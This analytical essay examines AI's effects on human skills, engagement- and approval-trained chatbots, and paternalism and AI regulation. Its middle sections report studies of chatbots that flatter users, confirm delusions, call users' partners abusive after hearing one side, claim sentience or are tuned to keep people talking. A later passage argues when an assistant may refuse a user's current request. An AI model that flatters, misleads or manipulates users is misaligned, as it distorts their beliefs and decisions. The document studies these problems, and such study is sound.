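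Someone who tries a problem before asking an AI knows where she got stuck, so she can ask a better question, and she can compare her own answer with the AI's. But the order may matter less than whether she does the thinking at some point. The group of programmers with the highest average quiz score got the code from the AI first and then worked out how it functioned. That group had only two members, too few to support a general conclusion, but their results show that asking first need not prevent learning. The four programmers who kept asking the AI to fix their own code had tried first, and their average score was the lowest.

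The effect of AI on skill also depends on what people would have done without it. Someone who would have solved a problem herself loses practice when AI solves it for her, but if she would have given up, she loses nothing and may learn from the solution. This could explain why ChatGPT's hints helped people who would otherwise have had no help, while unrestricted GPT-4 hurt students who would otherwise have practised. It also implies that the same assistant can be good for a beginner now and bad for her a month later, when she could manage alone.

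People's incentives also push them towards taking the AI's answer. Shen and Tamkin told participants to finish as fast as possible, and Liu and colleagues paid them the same whether their answers were right or wrong. Many workplaces and homework assignments create similar incentives, so the results may apply quite well there. They are a poorer guide to how someone uses AI when she wants to learn the piano or understand her daughter's illness.

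### Less learning and lasting loss

These studies provide fairly good evidence that people who have access to a chatbot often fail to notice its mistakes, and that people who let AI do their practice for them often learn less. Neither effect amounts to a lasting loss of a general capacity such as thinking or willpower.

Most of the experiments compare AI users with people who practised without AI. The AI users can score lower than the other group even if they have improved, as they did in the logic puzzles. Many of the tests also took place within minutes of the AI being removed, when boredom or annoyance could still affect the results. Nearly all of them covered one narrow skill, and a programmer who cannot explain an unfamiliar library may still reason as well as ever about matters outside programming.

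Persistence comes closest to a general capacity, since, according to Ferdman, the other capacities depend on willpower. If a few minutes with AI weakened it, many other abilities could suffer. But Liu and colleagues measured persistence by whether people skipped any of three questions, in an experiment with no penalty for skipping. That is weak evidence about whether someone will finish a degree or keep visiting a difficult father.

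The longer studies did not assign people to AI at random, or tested only one skill. Researchers who looked for a loss of ability did not always find one. Trattner mentions an experiment by Karny and colleagues (2024) in which AI helped people with a decision-making task while they had it, but had no detectable effect afterwards, good or bad.

None of this shows that people's capacities are safe. An hour with a chatbot could hardly destroy a capacity that took twenty years to develop, so short experiments would miss a slow decline. Older forms of automation give some reason for concern. Trattner cites research by Casner and colleagues (2014), who found that when airline pilots rarely practise, their navigation and recall of procedures deteriorate more than their handling of the aircraft. These are skills rather than general capacities, but the pilots had already learned them.

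### How to detect a lasting loss

Trattner, who studies how people use AI to check whether online claims are true, proposes two measurements that researchers often run together. The first is the cost of removing the tool, which is the difference between what people can do right now with it and without it. A large cost may only mean that the tool is good. The second is the lasting effect of having practised with it:

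effect = average later score after practising with AI − average later score after a comparison activity

Everyone takes the later test without AI, after a delay and on claims they have not seen before. Trattner recommends two comparison activities: practising without AI and doing something unrelated.

Suppose people judge 60% of claims correctly at the start. A month after the practice, those who used AI get 66% right, those who practised alone get 72% and those who did not practise get 62%. People who practised with AI therefore score 6 percentage points lower than those who practised alone, and 4 points higher than those who did not practise. A newspaper could report the 6-point gap as proof that AI damages judgement, although the people who used AI are better at judging claims than when they began.

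To detect a loss, researchers would need to start with people who are already good at something and test them before they begin using AI for it. They could then pay a random half of the participants to keep doing that work without AI for a year or more, and test everyone without AI several weeks afterwards. If the AI users scored lower than they had at the start and the others did not, the AI users would have lost a skill. To show that they had lost a capacity, the researchers would also have to find that they had become worse at tasks for which nobody had used AI. For the capacity to think, these tasks might include judging an unfamiliar argument, planning a journey with incomplete information and noticing a flaw in one's own reasoning.

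Keeping people from using AI during a trial would be difficult. In Shen and Tamkin's early trials, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even though the sessions were short. Such use makes the two groups more alike and hides part of any effect. A trial that would need about 800 people to detect a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation would need about 1,600 if 30% of the AI-free group used AI.

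The researchers should also let people whose skills had declined practise again, and record how quickly they recovered. A doctor who returned to her old standard after twenty procedures would only have been out of practice, but one who still missed growths after several hundred would have lost something much harder to replace.

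## Do systems built for engagement, approval or efficiency work against their users?

How much people lose by relying on an AI system depends partly on what its developers trained it to do. The same language model can power a tutor that holds back the answer or a chatbot that gives it. Developers often choose between such designs by measuring how long people stay, whether they like a reply or how quickly they finish a task, and any of these measures can improve while the user does worse.

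### Potato chips and salad

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who judges by her behaviour will refill the bowl. She may be delighted, or she may wish he had put it out of reach. If she had been eating salad, he could safely have given her more. Online platforms are in the host's position because they see what people do but rarely what they wanted to do.

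Kleinberg and colleagues therefore model each user as two decision-makers. One is impulsive and responds only to the item on the screen. The other thinks ahead, and they treat its preferences as what the user really wants. When an item appeals to the user's impulses, she automatically moves on to the next one. Otherwise, she stops to consider whether to leave. She also considers beforehand whether the app is worth opening.

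Suppose that, by a user's considered preferences, the first five items in a feed are worth +1 each and every later item is worth −0.5, because she has seen enough and could be asleep. If she stops after five items, she gains 5. If she goes on to 20, her total is 5 − (15 × 0.5) = −2.5. Her engagement is then four times what it would have been had she stopped at five, but she would have been better off not opening the app.

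In the full model, the length of a session varies by chance, and the averages are:

value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Here *v* is the average value of an item while she is still interested, and *W* is the value of what she could be doing instead. After each item, *q* is the chance that she is still interested, and *p* is the chance that impulse carries her on to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* "moreishness". In the example above, *v* = 1.5, *W* = 0.5, *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.9375.

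A user who expected to lose 2.5 would stay away. If a company kept making this feed more moreish, her sessions would lengthen to an average of 15 items, where she breaks even. Beyond that point, she would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the feed with the longest sessions gives the user no net benefit. This could explain why some very heavy users suddenly delete their accounts. Real people may underestimate how long they will stay, in which case they could keep using a feed for years even though it leaves them worse off.

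But a session of 15 items could also come from a feed that interested her throughout, and then she would gain 15. The company would record the same session length either way, so even a well-meaning company could make its users worse off by mistake. Many companies also have little reason to find out whether they are doing so. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains that social media platforms earn most of their revenue from advertising, so they need people to stay and see the ads.

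The model's main weakness is its assumption that the considered preferences are the right ones. Someone may sincerely intend to watch only lectures but have a better evening watching comedy. A hedonist would judge the evening by how the person felt, whatever they had planned.

### Experiments on social media feeds

Researchers have tested whether people want what engagement-based ranking shows them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, asked 806 Twitter users to rate the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had ranked highest for them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The algorithm's selection expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24). Users were slightly keener to see its tweets overall (0.06), but less keen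 to see its political ones (−0.18). Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Its political selections therefore seem to have held users' attention without matching what they wanted to see, while its other selections may have matched it.

Feeds based on what people say they want can look very different from feeds built for engagement. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that young adults' rankings of news posts matched an engagement-maximising feed less than random rankings did. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred a feed built from an interview about their wishes, and 29% preferred the baseline. But people may ask for a feed that flatters their opinions. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed became less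 partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side.

It is harder to show that engagement-based ranking makes people unhappy. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 users of X, formerly Twitter, to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. For people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and had no significant effect on wellbeing. It also moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off for people who had previously used it did not move their views back, perhaps because they kept following accounts they had found through it. Anyone who values self-government could object to this shift even if nobody felt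 worse, since these users had not asked X to influence their politics.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky around the 2024 US election. Compared with a chronological feed, an engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. After the election, participants whose feed was designed to limit the influence of the most extreme users enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based feed.

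The largest of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. It used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months, testing five alternatives, such as promoting posts that might appeal to both parties or adding reliable news. On average, hostility between supporters of the two parties fell very slightly, by 0.027 standard deviations. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The researchers detected no effect on wellbeing, and users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly when the extension added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

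This was a weak test of whether alternatives to the ordinary feeds would make people happier, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and changed people's use by less than half a minute a day. The result for X is more useful because it suggests that a company can sometimes make its feed less divisive without users spending less time on it. An earlier experiment on X, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), also found no significant loss of engagement when researchers changed how prominently hostile political posts appeared.

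### Chatbots trained to keep people talking

Companies can train chatbots for engagement too. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for the AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Engineers can measure engagement only after people have used a chatbot, so Meta trained other models to predict it. Some learned from annotators who chose the more engaging of two replies. Others learned from users' behaviour, including whether they wrote again within ten minutes. Meta used these predictions to select training examples and adjust the chatbot, then tried each new version on users for a week. Seven of eight versions raised engagement, by up to 8.8% on a measure of breadth and 19.4% on a measure of depth.

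The users may have benefited, since the share of instructions the chatbots followed rose from 59% to 85% over the same period, which people presumably liked. But a week of usage data cannot show whether they were better off. Someone may write again within ten minutes because she is enjoying herself or because the chatbot misunderstood her.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. These are only correlations, and people who are falling in love with a chatbot would probably talk to it for longer anyway. But a model that predicts engagement learns from correlations, so training a chatbot on its predictions could still reward romantic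 replies.

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) points out that conversations between people have natural stopping points. One interviewee complained that every chat with an AI system ended in a series of questions, much as social media apps encourage people to stay. Some of those questions may help the user.

### How ratings reward flattery

In training for approval, a second model, called a preference model or reward model, learns from raters' choices between replies. It gives each reply a score, so that the difference between two scores predicts which reply people will choose:

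probability of choosing A over B = 1/(1 + *e*^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose 60% of raters prefer a reply that takes the user's side to an equally good one that doesn't. A scoring system trained on their choices will then give the flattering reply a higher score. Suppose also that a chatbot writes 32 equally good drafts of each message, that each has a one in ten chance of being flattering, and that it sends the draft with the highest score. It will flatter the user 97% of the time, because that is how often at least one of the 32 drafts is flattering, even though 40% of raters preferred the other reply. Actual training is less extreme, because developers limit how far the chatbot can change and use other data as well, but it can exaggerate small preferences in the same way.

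Raters may prefer flattery partly because they judge replies so soon. *Position* (2026) argues that ratings from a single session favour replies that soothe users, agree with them and save them embarrassment, because developers rarely measure what happens later. At midnight, the woman can tell whether a reply is comforting, but she can't yet know whether she and her brother will be on speaking terms in a month. Sharma and colleagues cite Cheng and colleagues (2025), who found that people became less willing to repair a conflict after using a sycophantic AI system.

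### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to find out how often a chatbot might mislead people or take over their decisions. A transcript seldom shows what someone later believed or did, so they mainly measured the potential for situational disempowerment. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. A conversation had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information.

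| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
| --- | --- |
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
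| The same, about society and culture, or about health | about 5% each |
| The same, about software development | under 1% |

Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at a rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. Other chatbots may have higher or lower rates than Claude.

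Claude tended to cause these problems by agreeing too strongly with what users already believed, or by giving precise answers about things it could not know, especially other people's thoughts. It seldom caused them by inventing facts. It told some users that they really were victims of organised surveillance. It called users' partners narcissistic or abusive after hearing one side of the story, and wrote messages for users to send them. Some users sent these messages and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

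The measurements are rough. More than 95% of the AI ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so "moderate" counts as agreeing with "severe". The screening model also missed slightly more than a tenth of the conversations that mattered. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because they include only users who revealed it in the same conversation. The 8% figure could overstate harm, since it may include people who asked for a message, sent it and were glad they did.

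### Whether users and training favour these replies

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true whether the conversations risked distorting users' beliefs, value judgements or actions.

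Approval also remained above average when users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. A man who wrongly believes that his neighbours are spying on him, for example, may be grateful to the chatbot that agreed with him. Approval was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or accepted value judgements that were not their own, probably because those signs often included regret. Ratings can therefore reveal only harm that users notice.

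The ratings do not prove that people liked these conversations because they were disempowering. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker one. People who rate a chatbot may also differ from those who don't.

Even if users like such replies, training need not reward them. The researchers tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, generated 32 replies to each and had the preference model choose among them. Giving it more replies to choose from did little to change how often it chose disempowering ones. Anthropic's training seems to avoid the runaway flattery of the 97% example, but this preference model did not reliably protect users. The evidence is limited because the prompts were artificial and the AI grader sometimes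 judged nearly identical replies differently.

Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose during the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The increase came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months, so the new models cannot fully explain it. People also discussed personal matters more often, but the share rose within those topics too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. They may also have had fewer ordinary mistakes to report as Claude improved, which would make troubling conversations a larger share of the rated ones even if they were no more common overall. The trend is therefore weak evidence that Claude itself became more disempowering.

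### Time saved and practice lost

An efficiency score usually covers one task at a time. Suppose a trainee solicitor takes 60 minutes to write a letter to a client. One AI assistant writes it for her, which cuts her time to 10 minutes, and another coaches her, which cuts it to 50. A company that trains its AI to save time will favour the first.

Suppose the coaching saves her two minutes on every later letter she writes herself. Once she has written more than 20 of them, it has saved her more time in total than having the assistant write the first letter. The efficiency score includes only the time spent on the first letter, so the company has no reason to take her lost practice into account. If she were about to retire, losing the practice would matter little and the assistant that wrote the letter would be the better choice, but the score would be the same.

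Some efficiency scores could improve as users lose skill. A company might measure the time its assistant saves against how long a user would take to write a letter without help. If she took 10 minutes with the assistant, and lack of practice raised her unaided time from 60 minutes to 90, the measured saving would rise from 50 minutes to 80 even though the assistant had not improved. Her employer might not mind, since it would benefit from the faster letters now, and she might be working somewhere else by the time her lack of skill mattered.

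The Center for Humane Technology's *Preserving What Makes Us Deeply Human in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that handing thinking over to AI raises productivity for a while but slowly erodes critical thinking. The group, which campaigns on the effects of technology, gives no data for this. The experiments on students and programmers support the weaker claim that people often learn less when AI does their practice for them. Those experiments did not compare systems trained for efficiency with systems trained for something else, so the case against efficiency targets still rests mostly on reasoning.

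### Wanting to defer

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings might reflect a lasting human desire to defer. A man who asks a chatbot what to text his girlfriend, and sends what it writes, got what he asked for. Adults are entitled to take advice, and some need help writing personal messages.

This is a better defence of chatbots that make decisions for people than of chatbots that mislead them. Someone may want another person or a machine to choose for him, but few people who ask whether their neighbours are spying on them want a false answer. A thumbs-up from someone who has been misled is therefore poor evidence that he got what he wanted.

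Even the desire to let a chatbot decide may be an impulse. If the woman would be glad the next morning that she let the chatbot answer her brother, it probably served her well. If she would wish it had told her to go to bed, then by the standard Kleinberg and colleagues use, it served her impulse rather than what she wanted on reflection.

### When use is a sign of benefit

People also use some products more because the products are good. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, better content leads to longer sessions and happier users, and a feed that becomes harder to stop scrolling can still be worth more to its users if it also becomes more enjoyable. The researchers suggest that companies can learn more from how many people choose to visit than from session length alone, because people base the decision to visit on their considered preferences.

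Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has tried something similar. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that engagement and retention both improved after the company began rewarding recommendations that led to deeper sessions or to interests the user had not explored before. This is probably better for users than optimizing for the next click, but people also return out of habit, so retention does not prove that they benefit.

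Many general assistants may well not be trained for engagement. Nie and colleagues write that such products mainly aim to be knowledgeable, helpful, truthful and harmless, and the preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested broadly fits that description. Meta's AI characters are an exception, which Nie and colleagues say the company "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". A chatbot trained only for approval may still keep people talking if they enjoy being agreed with.

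### Evidence that would settle the matter

Companies could find out whether engagement benefits users by surveying them after sessions of different lengths. In the example where sessions average 15 items, the model implies that satisfaction would rise with session length up to about eight items and then fall. If satisfaction kept rising, the feed would be more like salad. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest interrupting sessions with breaks. People who are still interested will carry on, while those who were continuing on impulse will often leave. Surveys are hard to use for ranking because they produce far less data than clicks. But *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), based on a workshop with experts from seven major platforms, concludes that such signals have much unused potential for companies and society.

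To test whether systems built for efficiency work against their users, researchers could randomly assign trainees an assistant that does the work or one that coaches them, then compare the total time each group spends over several years, including on days when the assistant is unavailable.

To test whether a system built for approval works against its users, researchers would need to collect ratings some time after people use it. They could randomly assign people who ask a chatbot about a quarrel to either one trained on immediate ratings or one trained on ratings given a month later. Suppose 80% of people approved of the first chatbot's advice at the time and 70% approved of the second's, but a month later the figures were 50% and 65%. Training for immediate approval would then have worked against users by their own later judgement. If the first chatbot were still ahead after a month, that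 would support the view that it gave people what they really wanted. The researchers would also need to check whether the first chatbot's users had come to believe anything false, and ask the other people in the quarrels how things had turned out.

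## When may others decide which capacities to protect?

Suppose a trial found that people liked the franker chatbot less at the time but were glad of it a month later. Somebody would still have to decide whether to give it to people who would rather have the flattering one. Giving it to them for their own good, without their consent, would be paternalism. A doctor who hides a diagnosis to spare a patient distress acts paternalistically, and so does a state that fines adults for not wearing seat belts.

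A person can agree that she should keep a capacity and still deny that anyone else may make her keep it. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) ask in *Positive Alignment* who has the standing to define flourishing, and name individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates. All of them already make such decisions. Users write standing instructions for their assistants, companies train chatbots to refuse some requests, school districts ban chatbots, and parliaments outlaw some designs.

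### Why people should choose for themselves

Mill argued in *On Liberty* that society may restrict an adult to prevent harm to others, but not merely for his own good. One of his reasons was that a person usually knows more about his own circumstances than others do, and cares more about how his life goes. A bookkeeper knows whether she plans to stay in the trade for thirty years or retire in June, but an AI company doesn't, and a legislator has to write one rule for both cases.

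This reason is weaker when the loss is slow. The bookkeeper knows her plans, but she may not know how quickly her unaided skill will decline, while a researcher might. The researcher's knowledge would justify warning her but not stopping her.

Mill also thought that judgement, like a muscle, grows stronger only with use, and that people use it only when they make choices. A government that forbade certain tools to protect people's ability to write would take away a chance to use their judgement. It could preserve one capacity while weakening a more important one, since people need practical judgement to decide which of their other abilities are worth the effort.

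Those who decide which capacities to protect also have their own interests. A company can describe a feature that brings users back every evening as support for their wellbeing. A university may ban chatbots mainly to keep essays as a cheap way to assess students. Governments face a greater temptation to present their own interests as protection. Laukkonen and colleagues note that Chinese law requires generative AI to align with core socialist values, as the Communist Party defines them. Officials can present this requirement as protecting the public from harmful ideas.

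One list of protected capacities will not suit everyone. A ban on chatbots that write letters, for example, would deny a man with aphasia the help he needs to write. Nussbaum and Sen disagreed over who should write the list of what governments owe people, and that question matters more when the list restricts the people it is meant to serve.

### Children, crises and choices a system has shaped

Mill did not apply his harm principle to children. A nine-year-old cannot yet have a considered view about whether writing stories is worth the effort, so a teacher who makes her write one isn't overruling it. This argument weakens every year as children grow up, and by seventeen they may have considered views on many such questions.

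Adults in a crisis can resemble people who lack information. Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him, because the man wants to cross the river, not fall into it. Philosophers call this soft paternalism: interfering only to make sure that a choice is informed and voluntary. Under hard paternalism, the passer-by would hold him back even after he understood the danger. A chatbot could practise soft paternalism if a man in a manic episode asked it at two in the morning to write his resignation. It could suggest that he wait until the afternoon, which would do him little harm, and help him then if he still wanted to resign.

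Another argument for letting others decide is that the system itself may have produced the user's preference. Someone who has talked to a flattering chatbot every evening for a year may sincerely prefer it to a more candid one. If regulators treated that preference as a reason to leave the product alone, the company could avoid regulation by shaping what its users want. But parents, schools and advertisers have shaped everyone's preferences, so an official could use the same argument to dismiss any wish he disliked. The argument should count only where there is evidence that the system produced the preference and that the person would object if she understood how.

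Even then, the remedy may be to restrict the company rather than the user. A law against falsely claiming that a hotel is nearly full is similar to fraud law, and it isn't paternalistic because no guest wants to be deceived. A law that makes companies provide an off switch for autoplay gives users one more option. A law becomes paternalistic towards adults when it takes away something that a well-informed person still wants, such as an AI companion that tells her every night that it missed her.

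### The middle course in *Positive Alignment*

Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic writing in their own names, think AI developers have concentrated on preventing harm. They compare this with twentieth-century psychology, which learned much about mental illness before it studied what makes lives go well. A chatbot can pass every safety test and still flatter its users. They therefore propose "positive alignment", in which AI systems are safe and also support flourishing as users define it.

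They acknowledge that this could easily become paternalistic, since a system built to make people flourish might contain a hidden idea of the good life and steer everyone towards it. They therefore distinguish consented guidance, in which a user authorises a system to help bring her immediate actions into line with her higher-order goals, from imposition, in which somebody else sets or enforces those goals. A person could choose an assistant that simply follows instructions, or one that holds her to a goal such as becoming more patient or writing better.

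Laukkonen and colleagues compare such a system to a lawyer or doctor, who knows more than the client but leaves the final choice to her. The comparison helps their case less than they suggest, because doctors also have duties that patients did not write and cannot waive, and a medical board can strike off a doctor who neglects them. Laukkonen and colleagues accept something similar elsewhere, when they discuss holding an AI tutor to the professional ethics of teaching. So even guidance that a user has chosen will rest partly on standards set by others.

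"Human Capacities and Human Agency in a World Shaped by AI" calls for many centres of oversight, so that no one authority sets all the standards for protecting human capacities. An online community could have a council that decided how strict its AI agents should be, much as volunteer moderators do on Reddit. A parent could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity and add it to a general-purpose model. Governments could define broad outcomes and license private regulators to check whether companies achieved them. Groups that disliked the result could copy a system, change it and leave.

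Companies have tried parts of this. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project recruited about 1,000 people, chosen to be demographically representative, to draft principles for a chatbot. A model trained on those principles was less biased on several social measures and did equally well on standard tests. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and changed some of the rules for its models that the public disagreed with, but it rejected other proposals as too risky. These projects show that members of the public can write principles that a company can use, but not that anyone's life went better as a result. OpenAI also made the final decisions itself.

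Laukkonen and colleagues go too far when they write that any centralised attempt to define the good life "inevitably collapses into paternalism or authoritarianism". Many democracies have a national curriculum, which is a central judgement about what is worth learning, and parents can vote against the government that wrote it. A market in values also has problems. People often like being agreed with, so the most flattering package might sell best. The parent, not the child, would choose the homeschooling package. Leaving a package is also harder for someone whose assistant has stored ten years of her plans and letters. Many centres of oversight are a good defence against one bad authority, but they do not ensure that any of them is good.

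### A student who asks to be refused

Laukkonen and colleagues leave open when a system may resist, for the sake of a user's longer-term flourishing, what she says she wants. Resisting is easiest to justify when she has asked the system to do so.

Suppose a law student tells her AI assistant in September that she wants to learn to write legal arguments herself. She says that until her exams in June, it may ask questions and give hints but must refuse to write a finished answer, even if she begs. One night in March, with an essay due the next morning, she tells it she has changed her mind.

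Consent seems to support both responses, because the assistant would be following the instructions she gave when she was calm if it refused, and her current ones if it wrote the essay. By the definition of consented guidance, it should refuse, because she authorised it to put her higher-order goal first. But Laukkonen and colleagues also want users to keep the power to decide what a system pursues, and she is trying to use that power.

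It matters why she has changed her mind. She may simply be tired, in which case she still has the goal she had in September, and refusing serves it. Or she may have decided to leave law and train as a nurse. The philosopher Derek Parfit described an extreme version of the second case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian socialist who expects to inherit large estates signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he asks her to in middle age. When he does ask, she may feel that the man who could release her from the promise no longer exists. If the student has given up law, an assistant that kept refusing would be imposing her earlier self's goal on her instead of guiding her.

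The assistant cannot reliably tell these cases apart, because a tired student will say whatever works. But it can compare the costs of being wrong. Let *p* be the chance that her request is an impulse she will regret. Count the cost of giving in to an impulse as 1, and let *c* be the cost of refusing her when she has a good reason. On average, giving in costs *p* and refusing costs (1 − *p*)*c*, so refusing is better when

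*c* < *p*/(1 − *p*)

If four in five such requests are impulses, the assistant should refuse unless wrongly refusing would be at least four times as bad as wrongly giving in. Refusing would probably be that bad if she had spent the evening in hospital with her mother and would fail the year without the essay, but probably not on an ordinary night.

She could settle most of this herself in September by deciding that cancelling takes effect after 24 hours, that a named friend can lift the restriction at once, and that it lapses in June whatever happens. The delay would stop most impulsive cancellations but not a real change of mind. This arrangement is not paternalistic, because she granted the authority to refuse her and can take it back within a day. A commitment she could never cancel would be different, for the same reason Mill gave against letting people sell themselves into slavery.

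She could break her promise by opening another chatbot, and the freedom to leave that Laukkonen and colleagues want to protect makes this easy. Her university could protect her writing by requiring every assistant to honour such promises, but then somebody would have to track what she asked each of them, and she would lose her privacy.

Weak commitments can still help. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave some smartphone users an app that let them limit their future screen time. These users used social media and similar apps about 16% less, although nobody paid them to set limits. The economists also found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems, so those who would gain most from a commitment may not think of making one.

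### Rules in force and proposed

Most public rules do not wait for people to ask. The table shows where the main ones stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | What it mainly protects | For whom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act: ban on manipulative techniques | Applies since February 2025 | Autonomy | Everyone |
| EU AI Act: human oversight of high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Overseers' judgement | People affected by AI-assisted decisions |
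| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed in November 2026 | Attention and informed choice | Consumers, with extra rules for minors |
| EU KIDS Act | Proposed in September 2026 | Attention and human relationships | Minors |
| California and New York laws on addictive feeds | Passed in 2024 | Attention | Minors |
| California law on companion chatbots | In force since January 2026 | Awareness of talking to a machine, and safety in a crisis | Users, especially minors |
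| New York City school ban | Announced in September 2026 | Thinking and learning | Elementary and middle-school students |
| Los Angeles school moratorium | Announced in September 2026 | Thinking and learning | All students |

There is hardly any direct evidence of what these rules achieve, since most are new or not yet in force. Studies of similar measures are the best guide for now.

### Manipulation and oversight in the EU AI Act

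Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The article also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in harmful ways.

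This ban is barely paternalistic, since few people want to be manipulated. But its conditions exclude most of what a chatbot might do to the woman with the angry brother. Flattery that results from training on users' approval is hard to call purposeful, and a court would probably not count one family quarrel as significant harm. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, adds that the Act's drafters did not have people's relationships with chatbots in mind. Researchers do not seem to have measured whether the ban has changed any product.

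Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants, so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware that they may over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. These duties were to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws.

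Giving people the power to override a system does not make them good at judging when to use it. People who consulted the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiments usually accepted its wrong answers, though less often when they had rewards and immediate feedback. Overseers would probably gain more from learning quickly about their mistakes than from a better-designed override button.

The European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers addressed oversight in a joint statement on 16 November 2026, published as the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They want the EU to keep its existing laws strong and enforce them. Lower-risk uses of AI could spread faster, while uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse would need stronger testing and human oversight. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies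 that make them, which would help when protectors have interests of their own. Because the statement is advice, lawmakers or regulators would have to act on it before it protected anyone.

The advisers call for safeguarding "human agency" without confining it to one group of people. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary from a small American non-profit, examines whose agency this is through the imagined case of a housing-office clerk who oversees a tool that ranks applicants. She may move any name on the list, but she has 40 minutes for 200 names, or 12 seconds each, and she cannot see what the ranking left out. She formally has agency, while the applicant, whose home depends on the list, has no way to question it. A rule could fully protect the clerk's power to override the tool without helping the applicant. To help him, it would also have to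 give him reasons he could understand and a person he could take his objections to.

### Addictive design

Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Both are still proposals. The Digital Fairness Act would turn an existing directive on unfair commercial practices into a directly applicable regulation and add nearly twenty new obligations, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission published the proposal on 11 November 2026, before Parliament and the member states' governments had taken positions on it.

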